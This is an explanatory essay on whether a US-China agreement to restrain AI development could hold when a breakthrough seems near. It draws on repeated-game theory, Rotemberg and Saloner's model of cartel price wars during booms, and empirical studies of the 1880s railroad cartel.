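# Breakdown of mutual restraint when an AI breakthrough appears imminent

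## What keeps an agreement alive when no one can enforce it?

In a restraint agreement on artificial intelligence, rivals each limit how far or how fast they develop the technology. The rivals that matter most are the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest AI models. Supporters of such an agreement fear that an open race would push both countries into building systems they cannot control, or would leave one at the other's mercy. The main doubt is that the agreement might fail at the worst moment, when one side comes to believe that a breakthrough is close and would produce a system powerful enough to put its owner beyond challenge.

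The two countries could agree to a pause, a compute cap or a capability ceiling. Under a pause, both would stop training new models above some size or ability, either for a fixed time or until they had met agreed safety conditions. A compute cap would limit the computing power used to train and run large models. It could set a maximum number of specialised chips in one place or of arithmetical operations in one training run. A capability ceiling would rule out systems that can do particular things, such as carry out AI research without human help, however little computing power they needed. The choice affects what inspectors have to look for. Chips sit in large buildings that draw a lot of electricity, whereas an ability may show up only when somebody tests the model, and the developer may be the only one with access to it.

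An agreement between the US and China on any of these terms has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must keep it because it gains more by complying than by cheating. If two companies in one country signed a contract on the same terms, a court could order whichever one broke it to comply or pay, and the police would enforce the order. States have no such authority above them. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between two states only if both consent, and the US and China can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. A treaty can provide for inspectors and arbitrators, and they help, but either country can expel the inspectors, ignore the arbitrators or withdraw. Economists know the problem from cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, since no court will uphold a price-fixing deal.

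### Two dilemmas

How hard it is to keep an agreement without enforcement depends on what each side wants most. Suppose two countries can each either hold back or advance. Each of the four possible outcomes gets a letter, which stands for its value to one of the countries.

| | The rival holds back | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | C (mutual restraint) | S (left behind) |
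| **The country advances** | T (advancing unanswered) | R (open race) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by advancing alone (T), second best if both hold back (C), third best if both advance (R), and worst by holding back alone (S). Suppose T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. A country that advances gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival advances. Because advancing is better in both cases, two countries that reason correctly will race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Talking beforehand does not change this, because each country still does better by breaking its promise, even though it wants the other to keep its word.

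The order is different in a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together but may each run off after a hare. Here C comes first: C > T ≥ R > S. A government might have these preferences if it thought that winning the race was itself dangerous, because nobody knew how to control what the winner would build. Let C = 5 and T = 3, with R and S as before. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, and advancing is the best reply to a rival that advances. What matters is belief. If the country puts the probability of the rival's restraint at p, holding back brings 5p on average and advancing brings 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is the better bet when p is at least one third. In general the threshold is

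p ≥ (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)]

and it climbs as S gets worse. Two governments that both want restraint can therefore still race, each out of fear of the other. Which dilemma fits AI depends largely on how much a lead would be worth, and that is in dispute.

### The repeated game

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, neither side has an incentive to cooperate. But countries choose again every month or year, and each can base its next choice on what the other did last. This gives some force to a promise no one can enforce, because a country that breaks it gains something now but loses the other side's cooperation later.

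Write c, t and r for what one side receives in a single period from mutual restraint, from advancing unanswered and from an open race. Let both sides follow a simple rule: hold back as long as the other has always held back, and after any breach race for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let a payoff one period away count for δ (delta) times as much as the same payoff today, where δ lies between 0 and 1. A payoff two periods away then counts for δ², and so on. This δ is the discount factor. If the game has no last period that the players can foresee, complying for ever is worth

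c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ)

Defecting, which means breaking the agreement, brings t once and the race ever after:

t + δr + δ²r + … = t + δr / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as defecting when c / (1 − δ) ≥ t + δr / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c ≥ (1 − δ)t + δr, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (t − c) / (t − r)

The same condition has another arrangement that is easier to read:

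t − c ≤ δ(c − r) / (1 − δ)

The promise holds when the temptation to defect is no larger than the continuation value. The temptation is what a party gains at once by defecting while the other complies. The continuation value is what it expects from future cooperation beyond what a race would bring, which it stands to lose by defecting.

With c = 3, t = 5 and r = 1, the critical discount factor is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A little either side of it, the totals look like this:

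| Discount factor | Complying for ever | Defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 |

In a trust dilemma, t is smaller than c, so neither side gains by cheating while the other cooperates. Distrust can still destroy such an agreement, but not because the future reward for good behaviour is too small.

The discount factor reflects both patience and the chance that the relationship will last. A government may value next year at 95 percent of this year but see only an even chance that the agreement will survive the next election. If the agreement ends, the government's conduct today will make no difference afterward. Its effective discount factor is therefore 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, which is low enough that it defects in the example.

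The speed of response also matters, because a "period" is the time between a breach and the other side's response. If a payoff a year away is worth 0.7 of the same payoff today, and the rival needs two years to notice a breach and react, the discount factor for that period is 0.7², or 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. If the rival needs three months, it is about 0.91. Payoffs are larger over a longer period, but they all grow in the same proportion, so the threshold doesn't change.

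Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two countries that each expect the other to race will race, however patient they are. Most governments also wouldn't carry out a punishment as harsh as the grim trigger, because both sides would gain by resuming restraint after a breach. If they race for only two periods before resuming it, a defector with a discount factor of 0.6 loses 2 × (0.6 + 0.36) = 1.92 in future cooperation. That is less than the 2 it gained by cheating, so only a longer punishment, such as a permanent one, would deter it.

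The derivation also supposes that each side sees at once what the other has done. Game theorists speak of imperfect monitoring when the players have only noisy signs to go on, and it weakens the condition in two ways. One is that cheats may escape. If a breach comes to light with probability q in each period, the threat of losing cooperation shrinks in proportion, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (t − c) / [(t − c) + q(c − r)]

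If detection is certain, the discount factor again has to reach 0.5. It has to reach 0.67 if the chance of detection is one in two, and 0.91 if the chance is one in ten.

False alarms can also end an agreement. A jump in a region's electricity use could come from a forbidden training run or an ordinary data centre. If honest conduct looks like cheating in one period out of twenty, an agreement that ends permanently at the first apparent violation (a "grim trigger") will last twenty periods on average, even if nobody cheats. The parties can reduce this risk by punishing more mildly or waiting for stronger evidence, but either step weakens the deterrent against cheating.

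### Where the US and China stand

By early December 2026 the United States and China had begun to talk about AI but had not announced any limit on its development. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that a first dialogue had taken place during the countries' trade negotiations. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week. The White House and China's State Council then issued nearly identical texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments said they would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. (American officials write "super intelligence" or "SI", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Berkowitz (2026) noted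 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Chinese commentary treated November as the time to fill those gaps. 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents each side must report and how quickly, with consequences for failing to report. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a looser programme on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on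 AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most concrete result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account is vaguer. It says Xi asked for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it doesn't mention limits on development (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. He also said he would not allow strong regulation (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

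It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. A photo caption in Caixin's 24 November commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still describes it as scheduled for that month. No report found by early December describes the exchange taking place or producing anything. Governments can hold such sessions quietly, and they might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

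Neither country has yet promised to hold back development, so in the terms of the game there is no promise to break. The pledge on military decisions is the closest to a mutual limit, but it covers the use of AI, so a country could honour it while developing models as fast as it liked. The incident channel could become useful for monitoring if the two sides agree on what they must report. The US tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but those controls restrain only China.

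The public statements also don't show which dilemma the two governments are in. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official could say that out of a desire to win the race, or out of fear of being left behind despite preferring restraint.

If the two countries make an agreement with the payoffs of the example and a discount factor of 0.9, the temptation to break it is 2, well below the continuation value of 18. But the condition assumes that the temptation stays the same from year to year. If one country's researchers report that they are close to a system that would raise the value of advancing alone from 5 to 30, the temptation rises to 27. That is more than the continuation value, even though neither country has become less patient and inspections are as good as before. Cartels face a milder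 version of this problem in a boom, when cutting prices would win more sales than usual.

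## Why do cartels struggle most in booms?

In a boom, a cartel member has more to gain immediately by undercutting the others, but the punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal. Rotemberg and Saloner modelled how a sensible cartel would respond, treating its situation as a repeated game, or supergame, in a 1984 paper published in a journal in 1986 as *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*. They concluded that cartels struggle most in booms, whereas the usual view among economists was that they struggle most in recessions.

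### The no-cheating condition

In the model, N identical firms make the same product at the same constant cost per unit and compete repeatedly, with no final period. At the start of each period, all firms see how strong demand is and then set their prices simultaneously. Customers buy from the cheapest firm, and firms tied for the lowest price split the sales equally. After each period, every firm learns what the others charged. Demand is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) across periods, so a boom in one period does not change the chance of a boom in the next.

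The firms have an understanding about what to charge at each level of demand, and they enforce it with a grim trigger. If anyone undercuts the agreed price, all of them will sell at cost forever. The threat is credible because a firm whose rivals all sell at cost can't do better by charging something else. It would sell nothing at a higher price and lose money on every sale at a lower one. When everybody can see who cheated, the firms never have to carry out the threat, so its harshness doesn't reduce their profits. *Remarks on Rotemberg and Saloner (1986)* (2005) quotes a passage from Jean Tirole's textbook that makes this point. Rotemberg and Saloner conceded that permanent punishment is less convincing in an industry where firms come and go, and they allowed for this by using lower discount factors in their examples.

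Suppose that each firm earns a profit of π this period at the agreed price. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost Nπ. It therefore gains (N − 1)π by cheating. From the next period on it earns nothing, so it loses its share of everything the cartel would have made. If that share would have averaged A per period, the punishment, K, is

K = δA + δ²A + … = δA / (1 − δ)

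and the firm keeps to the agreement as long as

(N − 1)π ≤ K

The left side is the temptation and the right side is the continuation value. In the notation of the general repeated game, c = π, t = Nπ and r = 0.

If demand never changed, π and A would be equal and the condition would reduce to δ ≥ 1 − 1/N. Two firms would need a discount factor of 0.5, ten firms 0.9 and a hundred firms 0.99. In a lecture for a course at MIT, Ellison (2022) pointed out that 0.99 is a reasonable discount factor for a month. A hundred firms could then hold the monopoly price even if each took a month to notice a rival's price cut, and economists don't believe that happens. *Dynamic Competition*, the slides for the lecture (Ellison, 2022), lists reasons why real collusion is rarer than this rule suggests. Variable demand is one complication that could explain the gap.

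In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, higher demand today raises both the profit at the monopoly price and the gain from cheating. The punishment depends on A, an average over all future periods, which is the same in a boom as in a slump because today's demand doesn't help predict tomorrow's. A large enough boom can therefore make cheating worthwhile for firms that have kept the agreement for years.

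### The cutoff

There may be a level of demand at which the monopoly profit per firm, multiplied by N − 1, equals K. The firms can safely charge the monopoly price until demand rises above that level, when each would gain by undercutting the others.

In a boom above the cutoff, the firms can't increase the punishment, because it depends on profits they have yet to earn, but they can reduce the temptation to cheat by temporarily agreeing on a lower price. A cheat captures the profit its rivals would have made at the agreed price, so a lower price leaves less to capture. The cartel does best by cutting the price until each firm earns K / (N − 1), the most that any firm can earn without tempting the others to cheat. This limit is the same however strong the boom is. A stronger boom therefore brings more sales but no more profit, so the margin on each sale has to shrink, and the price falls as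 demand rises.

The cutoff and the punishment also depend on each other. Lower prices in booms reduce the average future profit A, which makes the punishment smaller. A smaller punishment lowers the cutoff and forces the firms to cut boom prices further. Rotemberg and Saloner proved that this process settles at a cutoff within the range of possible demand if there are not too many firms for their level of patience and demand varies enough. With too many firms, each would want to cheat at every level of demand. If demand varied too little, the firms could charge the monopoly price all the time. When several cutoffs satisfied the equations, they chose the highest because it is best for the firms.

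### An example with two firms

Suppose there are two firms, and normal and boom periods are equally likely. At the monopoly price, each firm earns 1 in a normal period and 5 in a boom. The discount factor is 0.6. With two firms, N − 1 is 1, so a firm that cheats gains an amount equal to its agreed profit.

If the firms always charge the monopoly price, each earns 3 on average. The punishment for cheating is 0.6 × 3 / 0.4, or 4.5. In a normal period, a firm that cheated would gain 1 and lose 4.5, so both firms comply. In a boom, it would gain 5 and lose 4.5, so an agreement to charge the monopoly price at all times fails.

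The firms might try reducing the boom profit to 4.5, to match the punishment. But the lower boom profit brings the average down to 2.75 and the punishment down to 4.125, so cheating still pays. If they reduce the boom profit to 4.125, the punishment falls to about 3.84. Each reduction is smaller than the last, and they end where the boom profit, x, equals the punishment that goes with it:

x = 1.5 × (1 + x) / 2 = 0.75(1 + x)

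The solution is x = 3. Average profit is now 2, the punishment is 3, and a firm that cheats in a boom gains exactly as much as it later loses. Rotemberg and Saloner used the same procedure for cases too complicated to solve by hand, starting with a large punishment and recalculating until the numbers stopped changing.

Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002), in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, give a version of the model that lets us convert these profits into prices. Production costs nothing, and customers buy a fixed quantity as long as the price is no higher than 1, so the monopoly price is 1 in every period. To match the example, suppose customers buy 2 units in a normal period and 10 in a boom. A boom profit of 3 per firm then means a price of 0.6. The price is 40 percent lower in the boom than in normal times, although customers want five times as much.

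A bigger boom would leave the profits unchanged. If each firm could earn 50 in a boom at the monopoly price, the most it could sustain would still be 3, and the boom price would be 0.06.

### Lower prices without a breakdown

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, cartels survive booms by cutting prices. All the firms expect the cut and make it together, so none of them has a reason to break the agreement. No firm ever cheats, and "punishments are never observed" when the firms follow their best strategy. The "price wars" in the paper's title are these joint price cuts, not the collapse of the cartel.

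Other economists have made the same point. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002) write in *Collusion and Price Rigidity* that the firms lower the collusive price instead of giving up collusion, and that the model doesn't predict actual price wars. Ellison told students that collusion is harder in a boom but that this doesn't mean it should break down. Tirole, quoted in *Remarks on Rotemberg and Saloner (1986)*, calls the result "not a price war in the usual sense" and adds that prices may even be higher in booms than in slumps. This can happen when the monopoly price rises with demand. If the monopoly price is 10 in a slump and 16 in a boom, a cartel that charges 12 in the boom is well below the monopoly price but still charges more than it did in the slump.

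Each firm in the example also earns more in the boom than in normal times, 3 instead of 1. Preventing cheating costs each firm 2 in every boom, which cuts its average profit by a third. If the cartel insisted on the monopoly price, its members would have a reason to cheat. The agreement survives because its members can choose any price. If they could choose only between the monopoly price and open competition, they would compete in every boom above the cutoff.

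### Patience, numbers and rare booms

How much the cartel has to give up depends heavily on how patient its members are. For the two firms in the example, Bagwell and Wolinsky's formulas give these results:

| Discount factor | Best boom profit per firm | Boom price as a share of the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 1.6 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.625 or more | 5 | 100% |

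When the discount factor is between 0.5 and 0.625, the firms charge the full monopoly price in normal periods and a reduced one in booms. Small changes in patience matter a lot within this range. A fall in the discount factor from 0.6 to 0.55 cuts the boom profit almost in half, because the firms give future profits less weight and those profits are also smaller. Below 0.5 the firms can't collude at all, either in normal periods or in booms.

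Adding firms makes cheating more attractive. A firm that cheats in a ten-firm cartel takes customers from nine rivals but risks only a tenth of the cartel's future profit. If three firms shared the market in the example, they would need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to collude at all and 0.77 to charge the monopoly price in a boom. Ten firms would need 0.90 and 0.94. In the general model, which has many possible levels of demand, more firms or less patience lowers the cutoff, so the cartel has to start cutting its price in milder booms.

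The frequency of booms also matters, because a firm that cheats loses its profits from future booms. Suppose two firms have a discount factor of 0.9 and, at the monopoly price, each earns 50 in a boom and 1 in a normal period. Cheating in a boom would gain a firm another 50. If half of all periods are booms, the punishment for cheating is about 230, so the firms can charge the monopoly price throughout. If only one period in a hundred is a boom, the punishment at the monopoly price is about 13, which is too small to deter cheating. The most each firm can then earn in a boom without making cheating worthwhile is 9.8, about a fifth of the monopoly profit. This limit is lower only because booms are rarer, since the firms' patience and the size of the boom are the same in both cases.

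### What the result depends on

The temptation to cheat grows with demand partly because the model assumes that a cheating firm can serve the whole market, however large, at the same cost per unit. A real firm may already be running its factories at full capacity in a boom, and would then gain little by attracting more customers. Rotemberg and Saloner considered a milder limit, in which each extra unit costs more to make than the last. In their example, the price still falls once demand passes the cutoff, but it rises again in very strong booms, when a cheating firm would no longer want to supply the whole market.

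The firms in the model also compete by setting prices, and the result is weaker if they choose quantities instead. Rotemberg and Saloner showed that the temptation to cheat still grows with demand when demand and costs are linear, but they also constructed a case in which it shrinks. Even in the linear case, they calculated that the price keeps rising in a boom and falls only relative to the monopoly price.

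Other assumptions keep the punishment for cheating constant. Haltiwanger and Harrington, in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, point out that with i.i.d. demand, firms' expectations about the future don't depend on current conditions. So in a boom they expect demand to fall, as *Collusion with Capacity Constraints* notes. If they expected the boom to last, they would have more to lose by cheating, and Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledged that this might be enough to deter them. The discount factor is also constant, and no new firms enter to share the profits.

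To adjust their price without conflict, the firms must agree on how strong demand is before any of them acts, coordinate on the right price cut, and be able to tell that cut apart from cheating. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) found that simple pricing algorithms with an intermediate discount factor learned to cut prices in booms, but only if both could observe demand. When just one could, the other treated its price cuts as cheating.

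The model also assumes that cheating is profitable for only one period. The other firms survive, and from the next period on they can sell at cost as easily as before. No firm can use its gains from a boom to drive its rivals out of business or to protect itself from their response.

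## Does cooperation really fail at the peak?

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a cartel is under the most strain at the top of a boom because its members can all see how strong demand is and don't expect the boom to last. Economists who changed either assumption found that cooperation was most fragile at other times, sometimes in a slump and sometimes in the months before the peak. Real cartels offer some evidence for choosing between these theories, but most of it comes from a few industries, and economists have interpreted the best-documented case in opposite ways.

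### When bad luck looks like cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel in which each firm decides how much to produce and then sees only the market price, not demand or the other firms' output. A low price could mean that demand was weak or that another firm secretly exceeded its quota.

The firms deal with this by agreeing on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces its agreed amount. When the price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to the agreement. A firm that secretly expands its output earns more straight away but makes a price war more likely. If the price war is long enough, secret expansion isn't worthwhile, so no firm cheats.

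Price wars still break out, because demand sometimes drops far enough to push the price below the trigger. Every firm can then work out that the others were honest, but they have to fight anyway. If they forgave a low price whenever bad luck was the likely cause, a firm that cheated would also escape punishment. Fighting these wars keeps the firms honest the rest of the time. Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen (1986), in *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, stress that no firm is defecting in such a war.

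We can quantify this using the payoffs of the two-country example (3 for mutual restraint, 5 for cheating and 1 for a race) and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the alarm goes off in one of every ten periods when both sides comply, and in six of every ten when one of them cheats. A three-period war is slightly too short to deter cheating, but a four-period war is long enough. With four-period wars, the agreement is worth about 25 to each side, compared with 30 if both could see everything. Even though neither side ever breaks the rules, they spend on average four of every fourteen periods at war.

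So in Green and Porter's theory, price wars follow slumps, but only slumps that the firms can't see directly. If they could see that demand had fallen, they would expect a low price and have no reason to suspect anyone of cheating.

### When the good times are about to end

In Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, firms can still observe demand, but it follows a regular cycle, so they know whether it will rise or fall next. The gain from cheating is still greatest when demand peaks, but the loss from being punished for it also varies over the cycle. They concluded that firms find it hardest to collude in recessions.

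Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, explains the reasoning by comparing two moments with the same demand, one when demand is rising and one when it is falling. A firm would gain equally from cheating at either moment, but it would lose more when demand is rising, because the most profitable periods are close and it discounts them less. For the same level of demand, the cartel may therefore have to charge less when demand is falling.

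Much of the apparent contradiction between Haltiwanger and Harrington and Rotemberg and Saloner comes from how they define a boom. As Fabra points out, Haltiwanger and Harrington call a period a boom only if demand is about to rise further. They count the peak, after which demand can only fall, as part of the recession. Firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's boom also expect demand to fall. In both models, cooperation is most likely to break down when firms can gain a lot by defecting now and expect less from cooperating later.

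The worst moment can still come slightly after the peak. Suppose two firms face a four-period cycle that repeats forever, and at the monopoly price each firm earns 2, 6, 10 and then 9. As in the earlier two-firm example, a firm that cheats doubles its profit for one period and then earns nothing. For each period, the table gives the lowest discount factor at which a firm would keep to the monopoly price if the cartel charged it in all the other periods.

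| Point in the cycle | Profit per firm | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trough | 2 | 0.23 |
| Rising | 6 | 0.41 |
| Peak | 10 | 0.60 |
| Just before the crash | 9 | 0.63 |

Firms with a discount factor of 0.62 could charge the monopoly price at the peak but not in the period after it, when they would have to settle for a profit of about 8.4 instead of 9. The temptation to undercut each other is a little smaller by then, but the crash is one period closer. If profits instead fell straight from 10 to 6, the monopoly price would be hardest to sustain at the peak, and the firms would need a discount factor of 0.65 to do it.

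Real booms are less regular than this, and a firm in one has to guess how long it will last. Kandori (1991), in *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms*, asked whether Rotemberg and Saloner's result survives if high demand tends to persist, and found that it can. A blog note by yyasuda (2005), *Kandori (1991)*, describes two cases in which it does. In one, the firms are barely patient enough to collude. They can sustain at most the same profit in every period, equal to the monopoly profit when demand is at its lowest. Since their profits never vary, the length of a boom makes no difference to them. In the other, there are very many firms and they are extremely patient. They look so far ahead that the long-run average of demand matters far more to them than anything they know about next year.

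Outside those cases, a cartel can hold together in good times if those times tend to last. In Bagwell and Staiger (1997), *Collusion Over the Business Cycle*, demand switches at random between booms, when it grows fast, and recessions, when it grows slowly. If fast growth tends to continue from one period to the next, the best prices the cartel can sustain are at least as high in booms as in recessions. If fast growth tends to give way to slow growth, the pattern reverses. Bagwell and Staiger treat Rotemberg and Saloner's surges as brief shocks within these longer phases. A cartel might therefore do well through years of expansion and still have to cut its price in a single month of unusually high demand.

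Macroeconomists have run into the same issue. According to *Endogenous Firm Competition and Cyclicality of Markups* (2018), models of collusion got their reputation for predicting low markups in booms because, in standard business-cycle models, output starts falling back to normal as soon as a boom begins. But after most measured shocks, output keeps rising for a while before it falls. Collusive markups should rise too as long as firms expect that growth to continue.

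### When nobody has room to expand

Fabra reports that Staiger and Wolak, in a 1992 paper, extended Rotemberg and Saloner's model by limiting each firm's capacity and found that this can reverse the result. When demand is high enough, a firm that cheats can't serve the customers it would win, so cheating becomes less profitable.

Fabra added that the same limit weakens the punishment. The other firms punish a cheat by flooding the market, but in a boom they have no spare capacity to do so. The cheat can keep selling at a good price to the customers they can't serve. In a slump, they have idle plants and can drive the price down to cost.

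Which effect is stronger depends on how tight capacity is. With ample capacity, Haltiwanger and Harrington's conclusion holds. With very little, colluding is hardest while demand is still rising, because a firm that cheats expects the coming boom to protect it from retaliation. In one of Fabra's numerical examples, the amount customers would take at a price of zero varies between 160 and 200 units over eight periods. Once each firm's capacity drops to about 45 units, collusion is hardest to sustain in the boom instead of the recession. With other demand curves and cycles, this switch happens at various capacities up to 81 units, so the theory gives no general rule for how much capacity is too little.

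*Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006) models firms that also choose how much capacity to build before they start setting prices. In a boom, these firms generally charge less than they would in a recession with the same current demand if capacity is expensive, and more if it is cheap.

### The railroads out of Chicago

Economists have tested these theories most often on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the east coast between 1880 and 1886, when cartels were still legal. Ellison (2022) told his students that the railroads hired a manager, Albert Fink, who announced the price each week and paid people to count the grain cars leaving Chicago. Each company therefore knew how much the others carried, but not whether they were giving secret discounts. Ships on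 the Great Lakes could carry grain more cheaply, so demand for the railroads jumped when ice closed the route for the winter.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of railroad prices and shipments to estimate supply and demand together, allowing for weeks in which the railroads cooperated and weeks in which they competed. This model fitted the data far better than one with a single kind of week. The average price was 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars, which took up about 28 percent of the time. In one price war, the price fell from 35 cents to 16 within a week, which is hard to explain by a change in the cost of running trains.

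The exact dates of the price wars are less certain, since Porter inferred them largely from the prices themselves. In the figures Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) collected for *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, press reports from the time imply trouble in 125 of the 328 weeks, while transport rates in an 1893 Senate report imply it in only 77. Both sources place most of the trouble in 1881, 1884 and 1885.

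Rotemberg and Saloner argued that the railroads departed from their agreement in years of high demand. They compared Porter's measure of those departures with yearly figures for traffic, ice and the national grain harvest.

| Year | Departure from the agreement | Wheat sent by rail (million bushels) | Days lakes closed, April to December | Grain harvest (1885 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 35 | 90 |
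| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 69 | 68 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 35 | 90 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 58 | 87 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 58 | 99 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 61 | 100 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 50 | 94 |

The railroads carried the most wheat in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years of price wars. Rotemberg and Saloner recognised that low prices could have attracted that traffic, so they looked at causes of demand that the railroads didn't control. Ice closed the lakes to shipping for longest in 1881 and 1885. The closures of 1883 and 1884 were equally long, but only 1884 had a war. They attribute the difference to the harvest, which was 12 percent smaller in 1883. This is plausible but a little too convenient, because with two explanations and only seven years, it isn't hard to find one that suits each year. The smallest harvest came in 1881, yet the railroads fought for most of that year.

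Testing Green and Porter's theory on the railroads takes some care, because Fink watched quantities, not prices. A company that gave secret discounts would attract extra traffic, so an unexplained rise in total shipments, or in one company's share of them, was grounds for suspicion. Both theories therefore predict price wars when traffic is heavy, but Rotemberg and Saloner's firms respond to demand that everybody knows to be high, whereas Green and Porter's respond to an unexpected rise.

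Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tried to separate the two. He allowed unusual demand to persist from week to week, which Porter had not, and let the chance of a price war depend on what had happened the week before. He estimated that cooperation continued into the next week 97 percent of the time, while a price war gave way to cooperation only 7 percent of the time, so a war would last about fourteen weeks on average. Wars were somewhat more likely to begin after an unexpected rise in total traffic or in one railroad's share, which he concluded gave some support to Green and Porter.

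The support is thin because the statistical link was only marginally significant and there were just 8 to 11 price wars, depending on how one counts. The link was also too weak to have deterred the railroads from cheating. In the lecture, Ellison said that a company that cheated could have gained about 10 percent in market share while raising the chance of a war by only a few percent. Fink may have been too slow to punish cheating, which would have given the companies good reason to cheat, and Ellison did find signs of secret discounts. Or Fink may have been watching for something that the surviving records don't show.

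Mariuzzo and Walsh measured surprises more directly, using weekly grain prices in Chicago and New York. The gap between the Chicago price and the price that New York traders agreed for later delivery shows what they expected transport to cost. A New York price that differed from what traders had expected indicated a surprise. These surprises set off the cartel's breakdowns. Predictable swings in demand did not, but they did affect how much the railroads charged above cost in weeks when the cartel held together, as Haltiwanger and Harrington's model implies. Ellison had found no such effect.

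Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found a similar pattern in the timing of official price cuts. While the lakes were frozen, the number of weeks until they reopened helped explain when the cartel lowered its rate. The companies knew the ships would soon be back, so they had less future profit to protect. Unexpected changes in demand and the arrival of new competitors also led to cuts.

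These studies suggest that the railroads could handle a change they expected by adjusting the price, and that they started price wars only when a change surprised them. This evidence is limited because there were so few price wars. Some of the cartel's instability may also have had nothing to do with demand. *The JEC Revisited* attributes part of it to the railroads' heavy debts and compares them with the express delivery companies of the time, which were all creditors and whose cartel never broke down.

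### Cars, cement and petrol

Rotemberg and Saloner's other evidence comes from industries for which nobody has found records as detailed as Fink's. For cars, they relied on the economist Timothy Bresnahan's study of 1954 to 1956. A model of collusion fitted prices in 1954, when the American economy shrank by 1 percent, and in 1956, when it grew by 2 percent. A model of competition fitted prices in 1955, when the economy grew by 7 percent and car production rose by 45 percent. We would expect this pattern from a cartel that can choose only between the monopoly price and open competition. But the study covers only one boom, and because car production fell sharply the next year, Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory would explain the pattern equally well.

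Rotemberg and Saloner chose cement because the economist F. M. Scherer had named it as an industry whose cartel kept breaking up in recessions. But in yearly data from 1947 to 1981, the price of cement fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percent relative to other prices for each extra percentage point of economic growth. They admitted that they hadn't controlled for everything that affects the price, such as the industry's capacity. They also had no direct evidence that cement makers were colluding in the years when prices were high.

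Domowitz and colleagues looked at many more industries, following 57 in the United States from 1958 to 1981. All sold mainly to other businesses, and in each the four largest firms had more than half of sales. The study focused on the 39 with the highest profit margins, where collusion seemed most likely. It estimated that a cartel's price in a typical industry of this kind would fall by about 40 percent if the firms went from charging the monopoly price to ordinary competition among a few large firms. In only two of the 39, corn milling and X-ray equipment, did prices ever fall by more than 20 percent in a year relative to manufacturing as a whole. Relative prices fell slightly during the recessions of 1970 and 1975.

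They therefore found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. Their annual data could have missed short wars, though they argued that a war too short to show up would hardly have deterred anyone. The industries also may not have been colluding much, since their margins were closer to those expected of firms acting independently than to a monopolist's.

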